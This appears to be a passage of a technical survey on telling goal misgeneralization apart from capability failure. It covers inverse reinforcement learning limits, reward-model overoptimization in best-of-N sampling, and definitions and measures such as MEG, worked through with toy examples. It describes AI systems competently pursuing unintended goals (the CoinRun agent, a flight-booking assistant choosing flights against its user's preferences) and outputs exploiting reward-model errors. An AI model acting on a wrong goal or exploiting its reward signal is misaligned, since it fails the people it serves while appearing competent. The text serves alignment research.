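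The proof uses two possible worlds that the recordings do not distinguish well enough. Each world's expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. Whichever policy the imitator learns, it does badly in one of them. The problem is milder when actions are discrete, as in board games or text, where earlier work shows that the error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that it helps to record experts whose behaviour covers a wider range of states, or to let the policy commit to several actions at a time. Committing to several actions would help a robot that drifts off course, but not an agent that skilfully cuts down the last tree.

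### The two failures need different remedies

The cause of a failure therefore matters to anyone who has to fix it, even if they care only about results. Ngo and colleagues argue that better predictions can make a planner with a wrong goal do worse. The hundred-level example, with the hazard at the right-hand end, illustrates this with numbers. Suppose a planner reaches its chosen destination with probability a and otherwise stalls. If it rates coins highest, its average reward is a. If it rates the right-hand end highest, its average reward is 0.4a − 0.6a, or −0.2a. Better predictions that raise a from 0.5 to 1 improve the first planner's reward from 0.5 to 1 and worsen the second's from −0.1 to −0.2.

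Without the hazard, better predictions would raise the second planner's average reward from 0.2 to 0.4, because it would stall less often in the familiar levels. Its developers would see the loss fall and might reasonably conclude that they were fixing the problem. But the planner would now run to the wrong place in all of the changed levels, up from half.

Research on learned reward models gives this argument a more general mathematical form. A *reward model* is a network that predicts how good an output is. Developers usually train it on people's comparisons between outputs, then use it to train or steer another system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, explains that a low average error is not enough because optimization favours the outputs that the reward model overrates, including some that were rare or absent in its training data.

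The simplest case is *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model generates N responses and a program returns the one that the reward model rates highest. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is worthless but is rated 1, while the others are worth 0.9 and are rated 0.9. The reward model's root-mean-square error (the square root of its average squared error) is only 0.01. With N = 10, a worthless response turns up about 0.1% of the time. With the same reward model and N = 10,000, one turns up about 63% of the time and is always chosen when it does, so the average value of the chosen response falls from almost 0.9 to about 0.33.

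Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that such examples reflect a general limit. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses, and let C measure how far a good comparison policy favours responses that the original language model rarely gives. For any method of choosing responses, and any C of at least 16 that the problem allows, there is a case in which the regret is at least ¼ × √C × ε. When C = 1,600, this lower bound is ten times the error. For best-of-N, the regret can grow roughly in proportion to √N × ε. These theorems cover only the choice among sampled responses, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar pattern for trained policies. The true reward becomes more likely to fall as an imperfect reward is optimized further, and less likely to fall the more closely the two rewards match.

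The size of the gap depends partly on how one measures error. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure error by how often the reward model picks the wrong one of two typical responses, and success by how often the chosen response beats an ordinary one. By these measures, best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, but it still goes wrong when N is too large. Their solution penalizes responses the original model would rarely give, and Huang and colleagues take a similar precaution. Both methods restrain the search, whereas a system that fails because it searches badly needs a better search.

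Even a small, accurate bound leaves open what will happen when the situations change again. Suppose two systems each have an expected loss of 0.001. The first heads for the coin but stalls at random in one run out of a thousand. The second heads for the right-hand end, and the coin lies elsewhere in one level out of a thousand. On these levels, both systems are about as safe as the defence implies. If the designers then release new levels, 60% of which have the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end, the second system's loss rises to 0.6. The first system's loss stays at 0.001, provided it stalls no more often than before. A new bound could allow for the change, but to predict which system would fail, the designers would have to know where each one was heading.

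## Can enough observation of behaviour reveal the goal?

The obvious way to find out a system's goal is to watch what it does. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a reward function.

Even an observer who knew exactly what a system would do in every situation could be unsure of its goal. Different reward functions can express the same goal in different units. Several goals may also fit the observed behaviour because the system has acted in too few environments. Finally, the observer may not know how competent the system is, which is the most serious problem because no number of experiments can resolve it.

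### Inferring the goal of an optimal system

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call the difference in units *representational unidentifiability*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which behaviour is best. This ambiguity is therefore harmless. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places give the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

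They call the shortage of environments *experimental unidentifiability*. In their example, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In another, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y. This choice shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

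An experimenter who could build any environment would need only a few experiments to identify the agent's goal. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other place, its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can contain many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best place, and the same method finds the worst. For every other place, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. With 1,024 places and a precision of about one part in a thousand, the whole procedure takes about 30 experiments.

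Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which the experimenter could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. They got better results by choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible.

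In the hundred-level example, an observer who knew that the system was optimal would need only one level with a moved coin to rule out R or R′. If the system went to the coin, its goal could not be R′, and if it ran past the coin to the right-hand end, its goal could not be R. However, no experiment could rule out a reward that is the same whatever the agent does, because every policy is optimal for that reward.

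### Inferring the goal when the planner is known

Few real agents are optimal, so most methods assume a particular *planner*, which means whatever turns a goal into behaviour, including all its limits and errors. A common choice is a planner that tries every action sometimes but prefers the better ones. If Q(s, a) is the total value of taking action a in state s, counting later rewards, the planner chooses a with a probability proportional to

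e^(Q(s, a) / λ),

where λ measures how random its choices are. With λ = 1, it chooses an action worth 2 more than another about 7.4 times as often. The agent's mistakes are therefore informative, because their frequency shows how much it prefers one action to another.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies a planner of this kind that also values some randomness for its own sake, and proves that observing it in a single environment still does not determine its reward. The value of an action combines its immediate reward with the value of the place it leads to, and behaviour shows only the total. Suppose that opening a door is worth 9 more to an agent than staying put, and that rewards one step later count for 0.9 times as much. The agent may get a reward of 9 from opening the door, or it may get no reward from opening it but value the room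 behind it at 10.

A count of unknowns shows how much remains open. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 10 numbers are free. More precisely, one can choose any value v(s) for each state, and the reward

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected value of v in the next state)

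will lead this planner to the observed policy π. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, richer data from the same environment does not help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

A second environment often helps. If the door leads somewhere else there and the agent opens it just as often, the agent probably values the door itself. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough, either in what actions lead to or in the weight given to later rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two or three experts who share a reward. It also describes a class of problems, including models of inventory control and wildfires, where no number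 of experts is enough to identify the reward.

Behaviour in one environment is sometimes enough to reveal the goal. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks with a time limit, a fixed starting point and actions whose results are certain. In such tasks, the behaviour of a planner like the one above reveals its preferences among whole courses of action. If those courses are varied enough, it also reveals the reward for each step. This can fail when results are uncertain. In the paper's counterexample, the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, so the agent behaves the same way whether or not one state carries an extra reward of 10.

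Despite these successes, a reward inferred in one environment may be useless in another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for planners of this kind, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the original environment because every reward that fits the behaviour has the same optimal policies there. The ambiguity can cause problems when actions have different results in a new environment. Suppose a jump always lands on a platform. The reward for falling into the pit below could then be any number, since nobody ever falls. If the jump fails 1% of the time in a new environment, a fitted reward of 1,000,000 for falling would add 10,000 to the apparent value of jumping.

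Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, a reward that fits the old behaviour can take any average value wherever actions have different results in the new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for any change, however small, in how much later rewards count. The hundred-level example has the same kind of gap. No training run reaches the right-hand end without finding a coin there, so any reward for reaching the end and finding no coin fits the observed behaviour.

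### An approximately correct planner

The observer may need only a rough idea of the planner, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* works out how rough it can be. If the observer assumes a perfectly optimal agent, the method tolerates no error in that assumption. If the observer assumes a planner that chooses better actions more often, the method tolerates some error. The inferred reward will still have the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often in every state.

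That condition is mild for an agent that makes only occasional mistakes, but it assumes that capability misgeneralization does not occur. Suppose the broken policy comes from an agent that is trying to reach the coin. On every new background it usually stalls, which is a bad choice for reaching the coin, so the condition fails. An observer who relied on the condition would wrongly infer that the agent wanted to stay at the start, when it had only lost competence.

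### Inferring the goal when the planner is unknown

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption of a known planner. The paper is concerned with people, whose mistakes are systematic, but its argument applies to any agent. It defines a planner p as a function from reward functions to policies. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

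Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Observing behaviour in more environments cannot help identify the reward, because a planner that ignores its reward can also output the policy that covers those environments.

Acting on an inferred goal could have serious consequences. Suppose a helper wants to serve an agent whose goal may be R or its exact opposite, −R. Let M be the difference between the highest and lowest returns any policy could get under R. The helper's policy falls short of the best return by some amount under R and by some amount under −R. These two amounts always add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more. Since behaviour rules out neither goal, the helper cannot rule out a shortfall at least half as large as the worst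 possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Everitt and others on corrupted rewards.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

A planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat, and the usual defence against such explanations is Occam's razor, the preference for simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then give three *degenerate* pairs that fit any policy:

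- a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

On these descriptions the agent has no preferences, is perfectly rational, or is perfectly irrational. All three are about as simple as an explanation can be. To illustrate the proof with invented numbers, suppose the shortest program for the policy is 10,000 bits long and each conversion between a policy and a planner-reward pair takes at most 50 bits. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be shorter than 9,950 bits. The three degenerate pairs are built directly from the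 policy, so they are at most 10,050 bits long, which is within 100 bits of the simplest possible explanation.

Reversing the goal also adds little complexity. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward before planning. Then −p with the reward −R produces the same policy as p with R, because the two sign changes cancel. A competent planner with a reward for reaching the right-hand end is therefore about as complex as a perverse planner with a reward for avoiding it.

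Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural case. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

"About as complex" still allows small differences in complexity. A simplicity prior usually halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so a pair only 10 bits shorter than another would be about a thousand times as probable. The theorems limit the size of this difference but do not show which pair is shorter. That depends partly on the programming language. The result would fail in a language designed to give the true pair the one-symbol code "0" and every other pair an extremely long code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result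 to "reasonable" languages, which can express the conversions and sign changes briefly. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and choosing one because it favours the right pair would require already knowing the right pair.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone does not exclude them either, since each pair has one trivial half. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses one pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet that requirement.

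Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation of human behaviour we would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They discuss an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable explanation has to state how much of each effect is bias, which people disagree about. The blog post *toy model of preference bias and extra information* adds that further experiments would not help, because full rationality would remain the simpler explanation of whatever the person did.

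This conjecture is less convincing for an agent in a simple game. "A competent planner that seeks the right-hand end" is a short description, and it may be the shortest way to specify the proxy policy. If so, it would be about as simple as the degenerate pairs instead of far more complex, but we still could not confidently select it on the basis of simplicity.

### Two descriptions of each policy

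The problem remains even if we allow only planners and goals that a researcher might seriously propose. Let R″ be the strange goal mentioned earlier, under which the broken policy is perfect. The table shows which policy results from each combination of planner and goal in the hundred-level example.

| Planner | Goal R: the coin | Goal R′: the right-hand end | Goal R″: the coin, or staying put on new backgrounds |
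|---|---|---|---|
| Competent everywhere | Intended | Proxy | Broken |
| Cannot recognise a moved coin, and goes right if it sees none | Proxy | Proxy | Broken |
| Stalls on new backgrounds | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The proxy policy can be described in two ways, as can the CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues trained. It may come from a good planner that seeks the right-hand end, which is goal misgeneralization, or from a planner that seeks the coin but cannot recognise it in a new place, which is a failure of perception.

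The broken policy also has two descriptions. Either the agent has a normal goal but cannot cope with the new background, or it can cope but prefers to stay put there. The second description is not obviously more complex, even though it sounds absurd, because both have to include the new background, one in the planner and the other in the goal. If the planner is at fault, we cannot tell from the policy whether the goal was R or R′, because the agent would stall either way.

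The intended policy appears only once in the table, but other planners could produce it too. For example, a planner that seeks the right-hand end but always gets distracted by a coin would go to the coin in every level. Success on the target distribution therefore doesn't prove that the agent has the intended goal either.

The choice between the two descriptions matters even though they predict the same behaviour in every situation, because they predict different results from a repair. Suppose engineers replace the planner in the second row with the competent one and leave the goal alone. The proxy policy becomes the intended policy if the goal was R, but doesn't change if the goal was R′. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't cover this kind of repair, because it concerns an observer who only watches the policy.

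### The assumptions behind a diagnosis

Behaviour alone therefore never shows whether a failure is one of goal or of capability. Anyone who applies either label also assumes something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour or a plausible goal. They note that people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

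The labels are not arbitrary, however. Most researchers would assume that an agent does not cross a level full of enemies and pits by accident, and that an agent which stalls when the picture changes has a fault rather than a goal of stalling. Knowledge of how image-processing networks usually fail supports the second assumption, but that knowledge comes from other systems, and watching this one for longer would not supply it. Some definitions of goal misgeneralization include such assumptions by treating some goals as more plausible than others before any test. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, likewise assume competence to derive limits on what an agent might do in a new environment.

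An observer can also assume the goal and study competence, rather than assume competence to study the goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's beliefs are easier to identify if the reward is treated as known. For a player who is serving, for instance, the reward might be 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and odd choices then count as evidence of mistaken beliefs.

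The necessary assumption can be as small as one number per agent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from several imperfect agents at once. Adding data can only shrink the set of possible rewards, and with enough coverage, none of the agents has to be close to optimal. But someone has to specify how far each agent's return falls short of the best possible return.

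In the hundred-level example, with a reward of 10 for success, the proxy policy falls short of optimal by 6 if its goal is R and by 0 if its goal is R′. An observer who assumes there is no shortfall can rule out R and conclude that the failure is goal misgeneralization. If the observer allows a shortfall of up to 6, R remains possible, so the failure could also be capability misgeneralization.

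## How do existing definitions tell a competent wrong goal from lost competence?

Researchers drew this distinction some years before anyone proposed a test for it. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, described both failures and suggested treating robustness (how well a system keeps working in new situations) as having two axes, roughly capability and alignment. Mikulik acknowledged that neither axis had an obvious measure, whereas ordinary robustness is the difference between two scores.

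*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines both axes in terms of a system's *behavioural objective*, the goal it appears to pursue, or more formally the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. A system has *capability robustness* if it still performs well on that objective outside its training distribution. It has *objective robustness* if the best possible policy for that objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the training objective.

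Readers of Hubinger's post objected that "well" has no definition and that nobody knows what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would be. The second objection is more serious. If the method assumes that the system is optimal, it will assign the broken policy the goal R″, under which standing still on a new background is not a mistake. Every policy, including the broken one, would then have perfect capability robustness. To allow for incompetence, someone has to supply a planner that makes errors, for the reason given by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

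Friedl and colleagues replace "well" with the strictest possible standard, calling an agent *robustly capable* if its policy is optimal under every change of distribution. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's readings, and learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A robustly capable agent would stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. This standard is convenient for proofs, but a CoinRun agent that occasionally runs into a monster doesn't meet it.

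Looser wording causes the opposite problem by also covering lost competence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes goal misgeneralization as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data, and gives the CoinRun agent as its example. The description also fits the broken policy, which learned to rely on backgrounds that never changed.

A wrong goal is easy to rule out when the goal is written in the program. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one researcher pointed to robots that search for the best route according to a reward function written by engineers. In unfamiliar terrain the search can get stuck on a poor route. Since the goal is known, the failure must be one of competence. A trained network has no such line of code, so a definition has to identify its goal some other way. One reader of Hubinger's post doubted that there is a clear divide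 between the two kinds of failure, and expected performance to improve smoothly with more data and computing power.

### Comparing agents with devices

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what a system did, an idea they take from earlier work by Orseau, McGill and Legg. The system may be an *agent*, which pursues some goal, or a *device*, which follows a fixed rule that nobody has optimised for anything. Each explanation gives a probability to the observed course of a run, or *trajectory*, written τ:

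p_agent(τ) = sum over goals g of p(τ | g) × prior(g)

p_device(τ) = sum over devices d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

Here p(τ | g) is the probability that an agent with goal g would follow trajectory τ, and p(τ | d) is the corresponding probability for device d. The priors are the probabilities the researcher assigns to each goal and device beforehand. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average over its test trajectories. If the reward is low and the device explanation fits better, the policy has failed in capability.

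To check the definition, Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities on a 20 × 20 grid, where each move goes up, down, left or right. They did not train any networks for this. They wrote four kinds of trajectory by hand:

- *In-distribution*: from a random starting square, the shortest path to a goal in its usual place.
- *Goal misgeneralization*: the goal has moved, but the trajectory still takes the shortest path to the old place.
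- *Capability failure*: from an unfamiliar starting square, up to 50 random moves. If these happen to cross the familiar route from the usual start to the goal, the trajectory follows that route.
- *Robust*: the shortest path to the goal, wherever it is.

Every accessible square had an equal prior probability of being the goal, and agents could act at random some of the time. A device detected only the kind of square in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and had a fixed response to each kind. All devices also had equal prior probability. In the results below, smaller numbers in the middle columns mean better explanations.

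| Trajectory | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method sorts all four correctly by using the route each policy takes, which expected loss leaves out. A policy that walks straight to the wrong square and one that wanders both miss the goal, but few fixed rules would produce the straight walk.

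The verdict of goal misgeneralization is more secure than the verdict of capability failure. For goal misgeneralization, the gap between the columns is 15.9, so the agent explanation makes the trajectory about eight million times as probable as the device explanation does. For the capability failure, the odds in favour of a device are only about 14 to 1. Fifty random moves in four directions have a negative log-probability of 50 × log 4, or 69.3, which is almost exactly the device figure. The device explanation therefore fits the wandering about as well as pure chance does, and it is favoured because the agent explanation fits slightly worse.

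The robust trajectory and the misgeneralizing one give the same probability that the system is an agent. Only the test reward distinguishes them, so the method can supplement the loss but not replace it. The formulas also assign each goal a probability given the trajectory. This indicates which goal the agent was pursuing, but whether that goal was wrong still depends on the intended goal.

The result also depends on the choice of priors, as the hundred-level example shows. In each of the 60 changed levels, a run can end at the coin, the right-hand end or the start. Suppose an agent reaches its goal 90% of the time and each of the other two places 5% of the time, while a device ends up in each place a third of the time. The rows of this table differ only in the prior over goals.

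| Prior for coin, right-hand end, start | p_agent for the proxy policy | p_agent for the broken policy | p_device for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.475 (agent) | 0.05 (device) | 0.333 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.305 (device) | 0.39 (agent) | 0.333 |

The definition gives the labels most people would expect under the first prior and swaps them under the second, although neither policy's behavior changes. Few researchers would choose the second prior, but the definition allows it.

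Longer runs reduce this dependence on the prior. In the grid, the agent explanation for the misgeneralizing trajectory would still hold even if the prior for that goal were about a million times smaller, because a long direct path provides so much evidence. Priors matter most when the behaviour is very simple, such as standing still.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the sums quickly become too large to compute in complex environments. One natural choice for p(τ | g) would require training a new network for every candidate goal and recording what it does, which is infeasible for a game like CoinRun.

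### Tuning a system to see what it can do

Shah and colleagues give a provisional definition that does not use priors. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if it can do the task well there after little tuning compared with what learning the task from scratch would require. The tuning might be a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. A model's goals are therefore the capabilities it shows without tuning, and it can have several at once.

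Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting,

1. the model is capable of the intended task,
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues' definition has no equivalent of the first condition. Shah and colleagues add it because they would call the failure a capability failure if the model could not have done what its designers wanted.

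Shah and colleagues give an example with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknowns, where the model first asks the user for the value of each unknown. When they then gave it expressions with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. The question looks stupid, but the model could evidently do the arithmetic, and a different prompt would presumably have stopped it from asking. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering.

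This definition also considers how the loss would change after a little more training, which could differ greatly between two systems with the same loss today. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "quickly". Suppose that an agent needs 200 million steps to learn the game from scratch, that the proxy policy would learn to find moved coins after another 2 million, and that the broken policy would learn to cope with new backgrounds after another 40 million. (Only the first number is realistic; it is the length of training that Langosco and colleagues used.) Tuning then takes 1% as many steps as the original training for the proxy policy and 20% as many for the broken one.

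| What counts as quick | Proxy policy capable of reaching the coin? | Broken policy capable of reaching the coin? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5% of training from scratch | No | No |
| Up to 10% | Yes | No |
| Up to 25% | Yes | Yes |

Only the middle row gives the expected diagnosis. In the first row, the proxy policy's failure counts as a capability failure, even though the policy runs and jumps as skilfully as ever. The amounts of training needed could also be reversed. A short period might be enough to correct for unusual colours, whereas an agent that has never learned to represent the coin might need a long one.

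If both policies count as capable, only the third condition can separate them. The proxy policy reliably reaches the right-hand end, but the broken policy reliably stays at the start on new backgrounds, which is also a task. Shah and colleagues chose only examples in which the model scores close to the optimum on a "non-trivial task". This excludes standing still, but they do not define "non-trivial".

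A proposal in the discussion under *2-D Robustness* could fill the gap by measuring how trivial the system's apparent task is. One would infer a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new setting, train a fresh system until it does equally well by that reward, and count the training steps. A fresh system would learn to stand still almost immediately, but would take much longer to learn to cross a level full of monsters. Inferring the reward function still requires an assumption about the planner, so the proposal moves that assumption without removing it.

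An appendix to Shah and colleagues' paper describes a case where the definition clearly applies. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice, by giving a weight to each flight's price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns from two past choices. In both, Alice took a non-stop flight and every alternative had a stop, so the choices reveal little about her other two preferences. The assistant happens to learn weights of 1, −5 and 2, and books an expensive night flight.

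Shah and colleagues call the meaning of quick tuning here a "thorny question" and assume that it means changing the three weights. On that assumption, the assistant is capable of choosing the flights Alice wants, so its failure is goal misgeneralization. It is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no weight for that. Goal and competence can be told apart here because the program stores them in different places. Most neural networks have no known set of weights that holds only the goal.

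### When a wrong goal looks like incompetence

A competent wrong goal is hardest to tell from lost competence in systems that only classify. Researchers who trained a network to recognise malignant skin lesions noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Shah and colleagues count this as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, in which the network's goal is to detect rulers and its capability is detecting features of images.

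Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same network. A network that has learned to look for rulers will simply be bad at recognising cancer when tested on more varied photographs. Hadshar argues that in realistic settings a wrong goal may often lead to a visible failure of capability, and that a company is unlikely to deploy a system that fails visibly.

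This is right if competence means doing the intended task. The definitions above measure it on some other task, though, and a ruler detector can be excellent at finding rulers. Not every wrong goal will be visible before deployment either, since testers may never encounter a situation that distinguishes it from the intended one. But the example does expose a weakness. The CoinRun agent's running and jumping are evidence of skill wherever it is heading, whereas a classifier only outputs an answer such as "malignant", which gives no evidence of skill separate from its goal. Langosco and colleagues agree that the two failures are difficult to separate outside reinforcement learning. They think that within it, capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to understanding what it rewards.

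Hadshar also points out that the known examples establish only *behavioural* goal misgeneralization. The systems act as if they had the wrong goal, but a simple habit might produce the same actions. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, since their definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal. Hadshar allows that the difference may not matter if the system is capable enough.

Some alignment researchers object to the name "misgeneralization" because it suggests that the system had the right goal and extended it wrongly to new cases. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, but they mostly wanted things like food and sex. The people who invented contraceptives had never had a goal of having descendants, so they were not misapplying one. A trained system may similarly have a mixture of drives that happened to produce the right behaviour in training and then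 fell out of balance. Repairing it would mean replacing those drives with a single goal rather than correcting a mistaken concept, and using one name for both problems may hide that difference.

Monster Gridworld, an environment from Shah and colleagues, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent has learned a wrong goal or lost competence. The agent gains a point for each apple, loses one whenever a monster catches it, and can collect shields for protection. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and mostly neglected the apples. It may have misjudged when shields are useful, or it may have valued both shields and apples in a balance that worked well only while there were monsters.

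Defenders of the name "goal misgeneralization" usually say that "goal" refers to the behavioural goal. "Avoid monsters and collect apples" described what the agent did in training but not what it did later, whatever was happening inside it. The word is harmless in that sense, but a diagnosis of goal misgeneralization then gives little guidance on what to repair.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

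*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a number. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is based on how well a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function U, predicts what a policy does.

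A goal predicts nothing until one says how competently the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that is possible, they find the most random policy that achieves it, in order to assume as little as possible about everything else. In the usual setting for reinforcement learning, these policies resemble the imperfect planner that inverse reinforcement learning often assumes: they choose an action of value Q with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). A larger β means fewer mistakes, β = 0 means random choices, and a negative β gives a policy that works against the goal. Calling these policies π_β, the measure is

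MEG(π) = maximum over β of the average, when π acts, of the sum over its decisions of [log π_β(a) − log(1/k)],

where a is the action that π takes and k is the number of actions available. The second logarithm is the score of a random guess, so MEG shows how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than guessing does.

For example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It can smell which one, and it goes the right way 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction comes from β = log 2, which also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log(1/2) = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two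 options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies a negative score instead.

MEG measured against the intended goal gives no information beyond expected loss, which follows from a formula in the same paper. At β = 0, the sum in the definition is 0 for every policy. As β increases, the sum's average changes at a rate equal to the expected utility of π minus the expected utility of π_β. The policy π therefore affects MEG only through its expected utility, so two policies with the same return under R always have the same MEG for R. Any further information has to come from measuring MEG against other goals.

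In the hundred-level example, the 40 familiar levels have two destinations (the start, or the right-hand end with its coin) and the 60 changed levels have three, so the highest possible score is 0.4 × log 2 + 0.6 × log 3, or about 0.94.

| Policy | MEG for R (the coin) | MEG for R′ (the right-hand end) | MEG for R″ (the coin, or staying put on new backgrounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
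| Proxy | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |

The zeros arise because each policy, when judged by a goal other than its own, succeeds in 40% of levels, the same rate as choosing a destination at random. The middle column distinguishes the proxy policy from the broken one. But all three policies get the top score if a researcher doesn't know which goal to try and has a computer search for the best one.

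MacDermott and colleagues recognise a more general form of this problem. If goals may refer to a policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, a reward for doing whatever the policy does, predicts it perfectly. They suggest considering only goals about other things, such as places in a grid. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, for instance, would not be very informative. This restriction does not exclude R″, however, because R″ is defined only in terms of backgrounds and places. They also mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, but the result would again depend on how one measures complexity.

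### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind blows it one square further up with probability 0.3. The goal is worth 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. They measured MEG first for the environment's reward, and then for the best utility function that a small neural network could find. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and tested policies optimal for each size. In the other, they made the policy take a random action some of the time.

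| Policy | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
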